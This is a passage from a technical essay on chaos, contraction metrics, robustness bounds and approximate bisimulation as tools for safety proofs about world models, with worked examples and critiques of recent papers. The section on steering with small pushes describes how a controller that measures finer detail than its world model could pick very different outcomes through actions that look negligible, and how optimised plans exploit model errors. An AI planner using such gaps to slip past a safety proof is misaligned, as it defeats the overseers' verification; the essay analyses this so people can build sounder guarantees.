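Vonich and Hakim suggest that the models may be right about large scales. For 732 forecasts from 2020, they adjusted GraphCast's starting state until its forecast matched the weather that had actually followed. This cut the ten-day error by 86% on average. In a smaller set optimised over 32 days, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days. They argue that the atmosphere must be at least this predictable at large scales, and that the fast growth of small-scale errors may affect large scales only weakly.

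The adjustments may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they achieved similar gains by adjusting GraphCast's internal weights instead of the starting states. We therefore cannot tell from a good fit to past weather whether the starting state or the model was wrong. Vonich and Hakim narrowed the gap between the two models' gains from 64% to 10% by accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts.

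A learned model may thus damp differences that the world amplifies, and tests on the model alone will not reveal this. The robustness bound offers a check. If a model contracts at rate $\alpha$ in the ordinary metric, every real trajectory with the same inputs ends up within $D/\alpha$ of the model's, so any two real trajectories end up within $2D/\alpha$ of each other. If real trajectories actually separate by $\Delta$, then

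$$D \ge \frac{\alpha\Delta}{2}.$$

If the model contracts at 0.1 per day and real temperatures separate by 10 degrees, the model error must reach at least 0.5 degrees per day somewhere.

### Steering with small pushes

The same growth that ruins a forecast can let a controller steer with very small pushes. On the dial, a push of $10^{-10}$ radians now changes the angle by about one radian 33 steps later. If we wait for the pointer to land in an arc a thousandth of the circle wide, it takes about 1,000 steps on average. If we may first push the pointer by up to a thousandth of a turn either way, the reachable angles span 0.002 turns, and after nine doublings they cover the whole circle. Some allowed push therefore hits the target in nine steps. To choose it, we must know the starting angle to within about a millionth of a turn.

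In *Using Chaos to Direct Trajectories to Targets*, Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1990) showed how a small, carefully chosen change to one parameter of a chaotic system can bring the system quickly to a desired state. Their method still worked with a little noise and small errors in the model.

Spacecraft engineers had already exploited the same sensitivity. NASA launched ISEE-3 in 1978 to study the solar wind from near a balance point between the Earth and the Sun. Because of the combined gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun, small engine burns could greatly change its path. NASA used these burns and five passes by the Moon to send the craft to Giacobini–Zinner in 1985, making it the first spacecraft to visit a comet.

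Vonich and Hakim did a similar calculation with GraphCast, although they present it as a study of predictability. They searched for small changes that would carry the model along a chosen path. The weaker results in Pangu-Weather suggest that changes planned this way can exploit errors in the model used to plan them, as other optimised plans do.

Steering also undermines the common assumption in safety proofs that unmodelled differences behave like random noise. If a controller measures the state in finer detail than the world model represents, it could choose among very different outcomes through actions that look negligible in the model. However, it can steer only as far ahead as it can predict. In a turbulent fluid, for example, molecular noise would overwhelm the smallest pushes within a few turnover times of the largest eddies.

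### Does chaos make fine detail irrelevant?

In the 2021 essay *Chaos Induces Abstractions*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that chaos wipes out most information about a system's fine detail, leaving a few quantities that still matter later or far away. For example, if billiard balls collide without friction and each collision multiplies an error in a ball's direction by ten, a prediction of that direction loses ten digits of accuracy over ten collisions. The total energy remains predictable because collisions conserve it, although a model's own errors in the energy would still add up. Similarly, an engineer can predict the pressure of a gas from its volume, its energy and the number of molecules, without knowing where any molecule is.

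This is compatible with steering, because how much information survives depends on how precisely someone can measure. Frictionless collisions are reversible, so the balls' exact positions and velocities always contain the full record of their past, but that record eventually becomes too fine for any given instrument to read. Someone who knew the positions and velocities to ten more digits could predict and steer for ten more collisions.

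Whether a model can safely omit fine detail depends on whether the system damps or amplifies it. A litre of air contains about $2.7\times10^{22}$ molecules in chaotic motion, but the number in either half typically differs from its average by less than one part in a hundred billion, and any larger imbalance soon evens out. A model of the litre can safely omit the molecular detail because the coarse variables average it out and damp what remains. In the atmosphere, winds and temperatures amplify small differences, so the random motion of molecules might help determine whether a storm hits a particular city three weeks later. A safety proof that leaves out the molecules therefore still has to cover both outcomes.

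## How can contraction be proved for a particular system?

An engineer who leaves fine detail out of a model needs to know whether the system damps or amplifies small differences. Proving contraction requires a metric and a check that the contraction condition holds at every state in some region. Simulation is not enough, because differences may grow only in states that nobody tried.

Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, uses a small benchmark that shows how the methods differ:

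$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_1, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -x_2 + x_1^2, \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 2x_1 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with both variables between $-2$ and 2. In the ordinary metric, gaps can grow at a rate of up to $-1+|x_1|$, so the condition fails once $|x_1|$ reaches 1.

### Matrix inequalities

The simplest approach is to look for a constant metric $M$. For a fixed rate $\alpha$, the condition $MJ + J^{\top}M \preceq -2\alpha M$ is linear in $M$, and standard software solves such inequalities efficiently. Every Jacobian in the box is a weighted average of the Jacobians at $x_1 = -2$ and $x_1 = 2$, so an $M$ that satisfies the condition at those two values satisfies it throughout the box. Dividing $x_2$ by 4 before measuring distance gives such a metric, with a rate of 0.5.

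With ten variables, $M$ has only 55 unknown entries, but if $k$ entries of the Jacobian vary independently, there are $2^k$ extreme matrices to check. Some systems have enough structure to avoid this. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) studies recurrent neural networks of the form $\dot{x} = -x + \Psi(Wx+u)$, where $\Psi$ applies a function with a slope between 0 and 1 to each neuron. With $n$ neurons there are $2^n$ combinations of extreme slopes, but the paper replaces the separate checks with one matrix inequality that has $2n$ rows. A network that fails this test might still contract.

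Sometimes the search fails for a good reason. One of their examples has two neurons and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ -4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Let $p$ and $r$ be the diagonal entries of $M$. When only the first neuron is active, the condition requires $r > 4p$, and when only the second is active, it requires $p > 4r$. No constant metric satisfies both. If the inputs activate the neurons in turn for one unit of time each, a gap in the worst direction grows by a factor of 1.9 per cycle, so a more elaborate metric could not prove contraction either.

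### Sums of squares

If $x_1$ can take any value, no constant metric works for the benchmark, but one that varies with the state does. In the coordinates $z_1 = x_1$ and $z_2 = x_2 + x_1^2$, the equations become $\dot{z} = -z$. The squared length of a gap in those coordinates is $\delta_1^2 + (\delta_2 + 2x_1\delta_1)^2$, and contraction at rate $\alpha$ requires

$$2(1-\alpha)\left[\delta_1^2 + (\delta_2+2x_1\delta_1)^2\right] \ge 0.$$

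This holds for any $\alpha$ up to 1, because a sum of squares is never negative.

*Sum-of-squares programming* automates this kind of argument for systems with polynomial equations, and *Stability and Robustness Analysis of Nonlinear Systems via Contraction Metrics* applies it to contraction. The entries of $M$ are polynomials with unknown coefficients, and the software searches for coefficients that allow the contraction condition to be written as a sum of squares. This search can miss valid metrics because some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares, as *Sum-of-Squares Data-driven Robustly Stabilizing and Contracting Controller Synthesis for Polynomial Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes. The computation also grows quickly with the number of state variables. If the condition has terms up to sixth degree in the state, the software must find a matrix with 20 rows for two variables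 and 2,860 rows for ten.

A simpler metric can give a tighter disturbance bound. Inside the box, the varying metric has a contraction rate of 1, but its lengths differ so much from ordinary ones that the bound is $17.9D$, compared with $8D$ for the constant metric.

### Interval bounds

When a neural network controls the system, the Jacobian is too complicated for either method. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) compute lower and upper limits for each entry of a matrix whose matrix measure shows whether the condition holds, then find the largest measure of any matrix within those limits. There are $2^{n^2}$ matrices with each of the $n^2$ entries at its lower or upper limit, but a 1994 theorem reduces the number that need checking to $2^n$. For ten variables, this leaves 1,024 matrices to check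 instead of more than $10^{30}$.

Interval calculations tend to overestimate the range of an expression. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, they put $x - x$ between $-1$ and 1, because they treat the two occurrences of $x$ as unrelated. Harapanahalli and colleagues show how much the order of calculation matters. In their example, one way of writing an expression gives limits of $-5.75$ and 1.5, while an equivalent way gives $-5$ and 0, and only the second proves contraction. Splitting the region into smaller pieces also tightens the limits.

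An earlier method by Davydov, in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025), needs only one eigenvalue calculation per piece. It replaces each off-diagonal entry with its largest possible absolute value, which discards the signs. For example, a three-by-three matrix filled with $-1$ has no positive eigenvalue, but after the replacement it has an eigenvalue of 1.

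Harapanahalli and colleagues trained a controller and a metric together for a ten-variable model of a four-rotor drone. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. The certified region is 20 metres wide in each direction, with speeds of up to 5 metres per second along each axis and tilts of up to 22.5 degrees. The guaranteed contraction rate is 0.1 and the metric's condition number is at most 50, so the disturbance bound is about $71D$. A model error of 0.01 could therefore become a gap of up to 0.71.

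They did not prove that the drone stays in the region, and in simulation some trajectories left it before returning. The benchmark has the same problem. At the corner $(2,2)$, $x_2$ increases at rate 2, so the state leaves the box immediately, and a certificate for the box alone no longer applies.

### Learned metrics with a separate check

Preciado divides the work between a learner and a verifier. The learner adjusts a polynomial or neural metric until it satisfies the contraction condition at sampled states. The verifier then checks the whole region and sends any states where the check failed back for more training. A sound verifier rejects any metric that violates the condition somewhere in the region, so the proof doesn't rely on the learner being correct.

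The check uses a grid. Let $h(x)$ be a quantity that must not be positive anywhere, and suppose it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If every state is within $\tau$ of a grid point, it is enough that

$$h(x_i) \le -L\tau$$

at every grid point $x_i$. For the benchmark with $x_2$ divided by 4 and a target rate of 0.4, we can take $h = -0.6 + |x_1|/4$. It never exceeds $-0.1$ and has $L = 0.25$, so $\tau$ can be 0.4, and a grid of nine by nine points is fine enough. In ten dimensions, the same $L$ and margin would require 17 points along each axis, or two trillion in total.

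| What the check must handle | 2 variables | 10 variables | 20 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares: rows in the matrix | 20 | 2,860 | 35,420 |
| Interval bounds: extreme matrices per piece | 4 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Grid: points | 81 | $2\times10^{12}$ | $4\times10^{27}$ |

A valid metric can still fail the grid check if its true margin is smaller than $L\tau$. For systems that move in steps, *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) avoids derivatives by comparing the distance between two nearby states before and after a step. It first verifies that trajectories cannot leave the region. A general-purpose program for verifying neural networks then checks the comparison for every state in the region.

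### Can samples replace equations?

Basu, Dey and Jagtap (2025), in *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems*, try to prove incremental input-to-state stability (incremental ISS) for a system whose equations they do not use. They can only choose a state and an input and observe the next state. They look for a function $V(x,\hat x)$ that measures the separation of two states. With $r = |x-\hat x|$, it must satisfy

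$$k_1r \le V(x,\hat x) \le k_2r, \qquad V(x^+,\hat x^+) - V(x,\hat x) \le -k_3r + k_u|u-\hat u|,$$

where $x^+$ and $\hat x^+$ are the next states.

They first sample states and inputs so densely that every state and input is within $\varepsilon$ of a sample. A neural network with 20 hidden neurons serves as $V$. Training looks for the smallest number $\eta$ such that no inequality is violated by more than $\eta$ at the samples, so a negative $\eta$ is a margin. Moving from a sample to a state between samples can use up at most $\mathcal{L}\varepsilon$ of that margin. In their examples,

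$$\mathcal{L} = \sqrt2\,L_V(L_x+L_u+1) + 2(k_3+k_u),$$

where $L_V$ limits how steep the network is, and $L_x$ and $L_u$ limit how sharply the next state can depend on the current state and input. Training enforces $L_V$, but $L_x$ and $L_u$ are estimates from data. If $\eta + \mathcal{L}\varepsilon \le 0$, the inequalities hold for all states and inputs.

The first case study is $x_{k+1} = x_k + 0.01(-\sqrt{x_k}+u_k)$, with $x$ and $u$ between 0 and 0.5. Basu and colleagues report $\mathcal{L} = 4.264$, $\varepsilon = 0.000177$ and $\eta = -0.0008$, which pass the test by about 0.00005. The second case study, an electric motor, passes by 0.004. Training took 10 minutes for the first system and 15 minutes for the second.

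No function can pass this test as written. When a state is paired with itself, $r = 0$, and a margin of 0.0008 requires $V$ to be at least 0.0008 and at most $-0.0008$. Leaving out pairs of nearby states would remove the contradiction, but the guarantee would then cover only larger gaps. The two states in each pair would have to be at least 0.0016 apart in the first example and at least 0.5 apart in the motor example. No two states in the motor example's region are more than 0.29 apart, so no pairs would remain.

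The estimated constants are also wrong. A square root is infinitely steep at zero, so the first system has no finite $L_x$, although the estimate was 1. Below $x = 0.0001$, with no input, the next state is negative and has no real square root, so the rule is undefined there. The samples are about 0.00035 apart, so they can miss this region entirely. For the motor, the published equations give an $L_x$ of about 0.9 instead of the estimated 0.048, and with 0.9 the test narrowly fails. The equations still show directly that the motor contracts, because each step multiplies every gap by about 0.9.

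Very different total rewards from two nearby starting states would also be evidence against incremental ISS, by the equivalence that Pfrommer and colleagues proved. They show that one reward per coordinate can be enough to tell states apart. But a test that adds up rewards in only one way can miss a problem. If each step changes $x$ to $-x$, gaps never shrink, yet a reward equal to $x$ adds up to zero over any even number of steps. Their theorem therefore covers every suitable weighting of future rewards, or rewards that change over time. No finite set of trials can check all of those, so the theorem does not provide a certificate by itself.

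### Controllers that make trajectories converge

An engineer can also choose a controller that makes a system contract, instead of proving that it already does. Two designs do this when part of the system's equations is unknown. Both use *Gaussian process regression*, a statistical method that estimates the unknown part from samples and gives how uncertain that estimate is at each state. The controller cancels the estimated part and adds damping.

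The earlier design, from *Controller for Incremental Input-to-State Practical Stabilization of Partially Unknown Systems* (Sangeerth, Sundarsingh and colleagues, 2025), bounds the model error separately at each of two states. The two errors could point in opposite directions, so the bound on the distance between trajectories includes a constant that doesn't shrink as the states get closer. For a simulated robot arm with two joints, this constant is 8.6, but no two states in the arm's permitted region are more than about 4.5 apart. The bound is therefore useless for this arm, even though the simulated trajectories do approach each other.

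*Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems* (Sangeerth, Ghosh and Jagtap, 2026) removes the constant by also bounding how fast the error changes from state to state, so that nearby states have nearly equal errors. It measures distance in coordinates that stretch to infinity at the edge of the safe set, so a state that stays bounded in those coordinates stays safe. For a simulated oscillator with 1,500 samples, the gap in these coordinates shrinks at a rate of at least 0.275 when the inputs are equal. Designing the controller took 19 seconds. A neural controller from the same group took 21 minutes to train and violated its stability conditions on about a third of the test samples.

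The newer design needs at least as many independent inputs as state variables, which the robot arm does not have. The design's guarantee holds with a probability of at least 99.8% if the complexity of the unknown part has a known limit. Sangeerth and colleagues estimated that limit from the simulation's equations, which nobody would have for a truly unknown system.

Both controllers also need to know the full state. With fewer sensors, a controller needs a state estimator, and Gokhale and colleagues prove that engineers can design the two separately. The controller must make the system contract when the controller receives the true state, and the estimator must contract on its own. If the estimator contains an exact model of the system, its error shrinks whatever the system does. The error then affects the system but the system doesn't affect the error, so no small-gain condition is needed.

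They also allow for a wrong parameter. Suppose it causes an error of at most 0.01 in the estimator's equations and the estimator contracts at rate 2. Its estimate ends up within 0.005 of the true state. If each unit of that error changes the system's rate by 3, and the controlled system contracts at rate 0.5, the system ends up within $3\times0.005/0.5 = 0.03$ of its resting point. (If the parameter also affects the controller directly, that adds a further term.)

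### Effects missing from both the model and the data

The main objection to all these certificates is that they concern a set of equations or a set of samples, and an effect too small for the sensors may be in neither. Suppose the certified model is $\dot{x} = -0.5x$ and the real system is

$$\dot{x} = -0.5x + 0.001\sin(1000x).$$

An instrument that measures rates to the nearest 0.01 would not detect the extra term. But that term's slope reaches 1, so the real system does not contract near zero. Two copies that start on opposite sides of zero settle 0.0038 apart.

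Preciado gives a condition under which a contraction certificate for the model also proves that the real system contracts. The condition requires bounds on both the size and the slope of the model error, and Preciado points out that a good fit to the data does not guarantee a bound on the slope.

Many safety proofs do not require the real system to contract. We can treat the extra term as a disturbance with $D = 0.001$. The model contracts at rate 0.5, so the real state ends up within 0.002 of the model's, no matter how steep the extra term is.

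The sensors' resolution can supply a value for $D$. Suppose a thermometer rounds to the nearest 0.01 degrees and the tank model has correctly predicted every reading a minute ahead. The model could still be wrong by about 0.01 degrees a minute. In the cooled tank, where a tenth of any gap disappears each minute, these errors add up to at most 0.1 degrees, well within a margin of half a degree. In the insulated tank, they could reach that margin in 50 minutes.

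This reply works only for effects that stay small. Readings taken at 70 degrees can't show a side reaction that starts at 75. The microbe from the fermentation tank may at first give off too little heat to measure, but it multiplies a thousandfold in under three days, so the first day's readings can't be used to bound its effect on the third.

The most convincing evidence for $D$ is often a physical limit. If a chemical analysis shows that the impurities in the cooled tank could release only enough heat to warm it by 0.3 degrees in total, they can never cause a gap of more than 0.3 degrees, no matter when they react. This limit doesn't depend on how sensitive the thermometer is, but it holds only if the analysis didn't miss an impurity.

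Statistical evidence is easier to get but covers less. *Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses *conformal prediction*, which turns past errors into a bound without assuming a particular distribution. If an engineer has 999 errors from separate tests and takes the 990th smallest as $D$, the next error has at most a 1% chance of exceeding $D$, provided it arises in the same way as the others. A run of 1,000 steps could still contain about ten larger errors, so each of the 999 numbers should be the largest error in a whole run. A planner that steers the system into unusual states breaks the assumption that future runs resemble past ones.

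If something can grow, the engineer has to limit the growth itself. For example, sterilising the fermentation tank every 24 hours means any microbes that get in can multiply by a factor of at most 11 before the next treatment.

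## Can a finite model stand in for a continuous system?

A contraction certificate limits how far the real system can deviate from the model, but it doesn't show that the model itself is safe. A continuous model has infinitely many states, so a computer can't check them all individually. With a finite model, a verifier can follow every possible step and either find a path to a harmful state or prove that none exists. It can also search for a controller using algorithms developed for software.

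### Matching in one direction or in both

Suppose an engineer divides the tank's temperatures into cells one degree wide and lists, for each cell, every cell the tank might be in a minute later. If the lists omit nothing, the finite model *simulates* the tank, meaning that every step of the tank has a matching step in the model. Every real trajectory then lies inside some sequence of cells in the model, so if none of the model's sequences reaches an unsafe cell, the real system is safe (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025, *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*).

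The model may also contain sequences that no real tank follows. If a heater warms the tank by 0.3 degrees a minute, a tank in the cell from 70 to 71 degrees may stay there or move up one cell in the next minute. The model therefore allows a climb of ten degrees in ten minutes, when the real tank warms by three. With a single cell for all temperatures, the model allows every temperature sequence, so it can't be used to prove anything about how the tank's temperature changes.

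*Bisimulation*, which Robin Milner and David Park introduced in the 1980s, requires matching in both directions. In its exact form, matched states must look identical, which is too strict for most grids. The approximate version allows a distance $\varepsilon$. An *$\varepsilon$-approximate bisimulation* is a set of pairs $(x,q)$, each with a state $x$ of one system and a state $q$ of the other, such that for every pair:

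1. The outputs of $x$ and $q$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$.
2. For every step from $x$ to some $x'$, there is a step from $q$ to some $q'$ such that $(x',q')$ is also in the set.
3. For every step from $q$ to some $q'$, there is a step from $x$ to some $x'$ such that $(x',q')$ is also in the set.

Every state of either system must appear in at least one pair. A simulation needs only the first two conditions.

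The third condition matters when the search for a controller fails. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 degrees and the tank must stay below 80 degrees. If some controller keeps the model below 79.5, a matching controller keeps the real tank below 80. If no controller can keep the model below 80, none can keep the real tank below 79.5, and the engineer should change the plant. With a one-way model, the same failure might only mean that the model is too loose.

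### The precision inequality

Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007), in *Approximately Bisimilar Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems*, proved that a simple grid provides such a model for any incrementally stable system. The grid points are the model's states. From each point, the model follows the real equations for a fixed time and rounds the result to a nearby grid point. It matches the continuous system to within $\varepsilon$, at the end of every step and for all time, if

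$$\beta(\varepsilon,\tau) + \mu + \frac{\eta}{2} \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $\tau$ is the length of a step and $\eta$ is the spacing of the grid. The function $\beta$ comes from the definition of incremental stability, so $\beta(\varepsilon,\tau)$ is the most that can remain of a gap of size $\varepsilon$ after time $\tau$. The model has a reduced set of inputs, and $\mu$ is the greatest distance between the state a real input leads to and the state its best substitute leads to. Distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate.

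The proof pairs $x$ with $q$ whenever they are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. If an input takes the real state from $x$ to $x'$, the same input applied at $q$ would lead to a point within $\beta(\varepsilon,\tau)$ of $x'$. Using the model's substitute input moves that point by at most $\mu$, and rounding to the grid moves it by at most $\eta/2$. The new gap is therefore at most $\beta(\varepsilon,\tau)+\mu+\eta/2\le\varepsilon$, so the new states also form a pair. In the other direction, the real system can use the model's input directly, so $\mu$ drops out. The errors don't accumulate because each step shrinks the existing gap enough to offset that step's rounding.

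Suppose gaps shrink at rate 0.5, so that $\beta(\varepsilon,\tau) = \varepsilon e^{-0.5\tau}$. With $\tau = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the left side is

$$0.0607 + 0.01 + 0.025 \approx 0.096,$$

so the condition holds. This is the limit $D/(1-a)$ from the cooled tank again, with rounding in place of model error: $0.035/(1-0.607)$ is about 0.089, which is below 0.1.

The theorem bounds the gap between the grid model and the equations, but the equations also differ from the real system. At this contraction rate, a model error of up to about 0.0055 per unit of time adds at most the unused 0.004 to the gap in each step, so the real system also stays within 0.1 of the grid model.

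A finite model may need a very large number of cells. If each variable has a range of 2, a spacing of 0.05 gives 40 cells per variable, and six variables give $40^6$, or about 4 billion. Halving $\varepsilon$ in the same system halves the permitted spacing and multiplies the count by 64. Longer steps permit a wider spacing because gaps shrink more between roundings. The table gives the smallest grids that satisfy the inequality for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, assuming the inputs need no approximation.

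| Step length $\tau$ | Cells per variable | Cells for six variables |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 206 | 76 trillion |
| 1 | 26 | 309 million |
| 5 | 11 | 1.8 million |

But the guarantee holds only at the end of each step. With long steps, the verifier needs a separate argument about what happens between those points, and the controller can react less often.

For a controller that holds its input constant during each step, Pola and colleagues replace $\mu$ with $\gamma(\mu)$, where $\mu$ is now the spacing of the permitted inputs and $\gamma$ is the gain from incremental input-to-state stability. For a damped pendulum with a motor, they report a 25-state model that matches the pendulum to within 0.25, using two-second steps and a spacing of 0.4.

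That figure relies on a decay rate of 2.08 per second, which is too high. With the published constants, differences near the resting position can shrink as slowly as about 0.35 per second. A gap of 0.25 can therefore still be 0.125 after one step, and rounding can add 0.2, so the inequality fails. This doesn't affect the theorem, and the simulated run did stay within 0.25, but a proof would need a finer grid or longer steps.

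### When differences do not shrink

If differences grow, $\beta(\varepsilon,\tau)$ is at least $\varepsilon$ for every $\tau$, so the inequality fails for every positive $\eta$, however fine the grid. The same can happen in a marginally stable system, where $\beta(\varepsilon,\tau)$ can equal $\varepsilon$.

The inequality is sufficient but not necessary. For example, a perfectly insulated tank with no inputs never changes temperature, so a model in which every cell leads only to itself matches it forever. When differences between states grow, however, a finite model often cannot match the system. Pola and colleagues show that no model with a countable number of states can match $\dot{x} = x$ to within any fixed $\varepsilon$. The system has more starting states than the model has states, so two different system states must be matched to the same model state. Each system state has only one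 future trajectory, so both trajectories must stay within $\varepsilon$ of any path the model takes from there. But the two trajectories eventually move more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so they cannot both stay within $\varepsilon$ of the same path.

The same argument applies to the dial whose pointer doubles its angle at every step. Two pointers that start at different angles are more than 90 degrees apart at some step, so no finite model can match the dial in both directions to within 45 degrees.

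For deterministic systems without inputs, Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer derive a lower limit on the average error of a finite model with a given number of cells, whatever their shapes. In $n$ dimensions, halving this limit takes $2^n$ times as many cells. The limit also depends on how far the dynamics spread trajectories out. Under the doubling rule on the numbers from 0 to 1, trajectories three states long form line segments with a total length of $\sqrt{21}$ (about 4.6). For trajectories ten states long, the total length is 591, compared with 1.15 for a rule that halves its input. The doubling rule therefore needs roughly 500 times as many cells for the same average error over ten states.

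Some of the computation is avoidable when only part of the state space needs high precision. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems*, give the first existence results for approximate bisimulations whose precision varies across that space.

### Disturbances and noise

A controller chooses its inputs but not the disturbances, and ordinary approximate bisimulation treats the two alike. Pola and Tabuada (2007), in *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems*, show how this can mislead a planner. In a version of their example, $\dot{x} = -2x + 2uv$, the controller picks $u$ between 1 and 2, and the disturbance $v$ lies between 0.4 and 1. A model with the three states 0, 1 and 2 matches this system to within 0.6. In the model, a step with $u = 1$ and $v = 1$ leads from 0 to 1, so choosing $u =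 1$ appears to be enough to reach 1. But if $v$ is 0.4, the real state reaches only 0.35, which is more than 0.6 from 1. Choosing $u = 2$ takes the state to at least 0.69 whatever $v$ is.

Their remedy is *alternating* approximate bisimulation. For every control in one system, the other must have a control that works against all of its own disturbances: whichever of these occurs, some disturbance in the first system leads to a matching state. The same must hold with the systems exchanged. Pola and Tabuada prove that a suitably built grid model has this property if

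$$\beta(\varepsilon,\tau) + \mu + \frac{\eta}{2} < \varepsilon.$$

The only change is that the sum must now be strictly below $\varepsilon$.

For random noise, Zamani, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2013), in *Symbolic Control of Stochastic Systems via Approximately Bisimilar Finite Abstractions*, keep the finite model free of noise and measure distance as an average. Suppose root-mean-square gaps shrink at rate $\alpha$ and the inputs need no approximation. Their condition is then

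$$\varepsilon e^{-\alpha\tau} + s + \eta \le \varepsilon,$$

where $s$ bounds the root-mean-square gap that noise opens during one step between a noisy and a noise-free copy. Noise therefore uses up part of the allowance for rounding. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\tau = 1$ and $s = 0.01$, no grid can give a precision better than about 0.025. The guarantee is also weaker than before, because it limits only an average gap. The theorem assumes that the noise vanishes at the resting point, which rules out a constant background of noise.

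### Building models from parts

A building with ten rooms and 40 temperature cells per room has $40^{10}$ combinations, about 10 quadrillion. If each room has its own model and exchanges heat with two neighbours, each model has to cover only $40^3$, or 64,000, combinations of the room's temperature and its neighbours' temperatures.

Saharsh, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems*, prove that two-way models of the parts can combine into a two-way model of the whole network. Earlier methods for stochastic networks typically gave only one-way models. They use incremental stability to bound first the average distance between the noisy network and a noise-free copy, then the distance between that copy and the finite models. They tested the method on a ten-room building and on rings of six to fourteen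 rooms. Building a single model of the whole ring failed beyond ten rooms, while the method based on parts still worked. The method reduces the work of constructing the models, but answering a question about all the rooms together may still require a search through their combinations.

### Learned models with measured errors

Researchers are also trying to train world models with a measure of how well they match their surroundings. In *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026), the best possible solution to the training objective is a bisimulation, so two histories that the model treats as the same give the same probabilities for rewards and for the next abstract state. The theorem assumes that the model can represent the true probabilities and that training finds the global optimum. Real training stops short of that optimum, and the theorem gives no bound $\varepsilon$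 on the resulting error.

*Deep SPI* (2025) measures how badly a learned model predicts rewards and transitions, and includes these errors in a guarantee that small changes to a policy will not worsen its performance. On a standard set of Atari games, the resulting algorithm matched or beat established ones in many cases. The guarantee covers total reward, but does not limit how far individual trajectories can diverge from the model's.

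Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, points out that current estimates of a learned model's error are conservative and often assume that the data will not change. In the paper's example, a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor finds a rarely used shortcut. The model predicts the shortcut is safe because the robot has never met the forklifts that use it. Delgrange proposes updating the error estimates as the robot learns and having the verifier mark such routes as uncertified.

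### Sound abstraction

The strongest world models that Dalrymple and colleagues consider are *sound abstractions* of physical law, and their definition is one-way. It has a real system with states $X$ and dynamics $f$, a model with states $A$ and dynamics $g$, and a relation $a$ that gives, for each real state, the set of model states that describe it. The model is a sound abstraction if

$$f \circ a \preceq a \circ g,$$

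with each side read from left to right. On the left, the real system takes a step and we then describe the result in the model's terms. On the right, we describe the starting state first and the model takes the step. The condition requires the model to allow everything that the real system can do, and it may allow more. The lists of cells for the heated tank are sound in this sense.

| | Sound abstraction | $\varepsilon$-approximate bisimulation |
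|---|---|---|
| Every real step has a match in the model | Yes | Yes, within $\varepsilon$ |
| Every model step has a match in reality | Not required | Yes, within $\varepsilon$ |
| Incremental stability | Not required | Needed for the grid theorem |
| If the verifier finds no safe controller | Inconclusive | None exists with a margin of $\varepsilon$ |

The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) similarly divides finite models into "sound" and "complete" ones. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) notes that existing bisimulation-based methods for obtaining the two-way guarantee all require some form of incremental stability.

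A safety proof needs only the one-way relation, and engineers can build sound finite models without requiring any stability. In the contracting example, every path through the grid model also stays within 0.1 of a path that the equations allow, even after a million steps. A model that is only sound has no such limit, so if the system amplifies differences, the model's paths may stray too far from the real ones for it to prove safety.

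## Why do contraction arguments fail in software and other discrete systems?

An engineer can build a sound finite model of both a tank and a program, but such a model does not guarantee that small errors in the program stay small. Small errors in the tank stayed small because there was a metric in which every step shrinks the gap between two copies of the tank. Most programs have no useful metric of this kind because of problems with distance, branching, memory and timing. A program that avoids one of these problems can still fail to contract because of another.

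### No distance smaller than one

The state of a digital computer is a string of bits, and a natural distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions where they differ. Suppose a rule $f$ multiplies every such distance by at most $a < 1$.

1. If $x$ and $y$ differ in one bit, $f(x)$ and $f(y)$ differ in at most $a$ bits. That number is whole and less than one, so $f(x) = f(y)$.
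2. Flipping one bit at a time turns any string into any other, and by step 1 no flip changes the value of $f$.
3. So $f$ gives the same result for every string.

The only programs that contract in this metric therefore erase their whole state in a single step. If we allow $a = 1$, a few useful operations also qualify, such as rearranging the bits, but these are marginally stable, so they don't correct a wrong bit.

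Counting differing bits is a poor way to measure the distance between numbers. In eight-bit binary, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, so they differ in every bit, while 0 and 128 differ in only one. The numerical difference is a better measure, but the same proof applies to whole numbers because neighbouring ones are 1 apart. Suppose a program simulates the cooled tank and rounds the excess heat to whole degrees at every step. An excess of 4 degrees becomes 3.6, which rounds back to 4, so copies that start at 0 and 4 never meet.

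This failure is mild. If we treat the rounding as a model error of at most 0.5 degrees per step, the bound $D/(1-a)$ shows that the program stays within 5 degrees of the exact rule. Storing more decimal places reduces the rounding error, and the bound shrinks in proportion. But much of a computer's state consists of passwords, memory addresses and instruction codes, for which numerical closeness means little. For example, memory addresses 4,000 and 4,001 can hold unrelated data.

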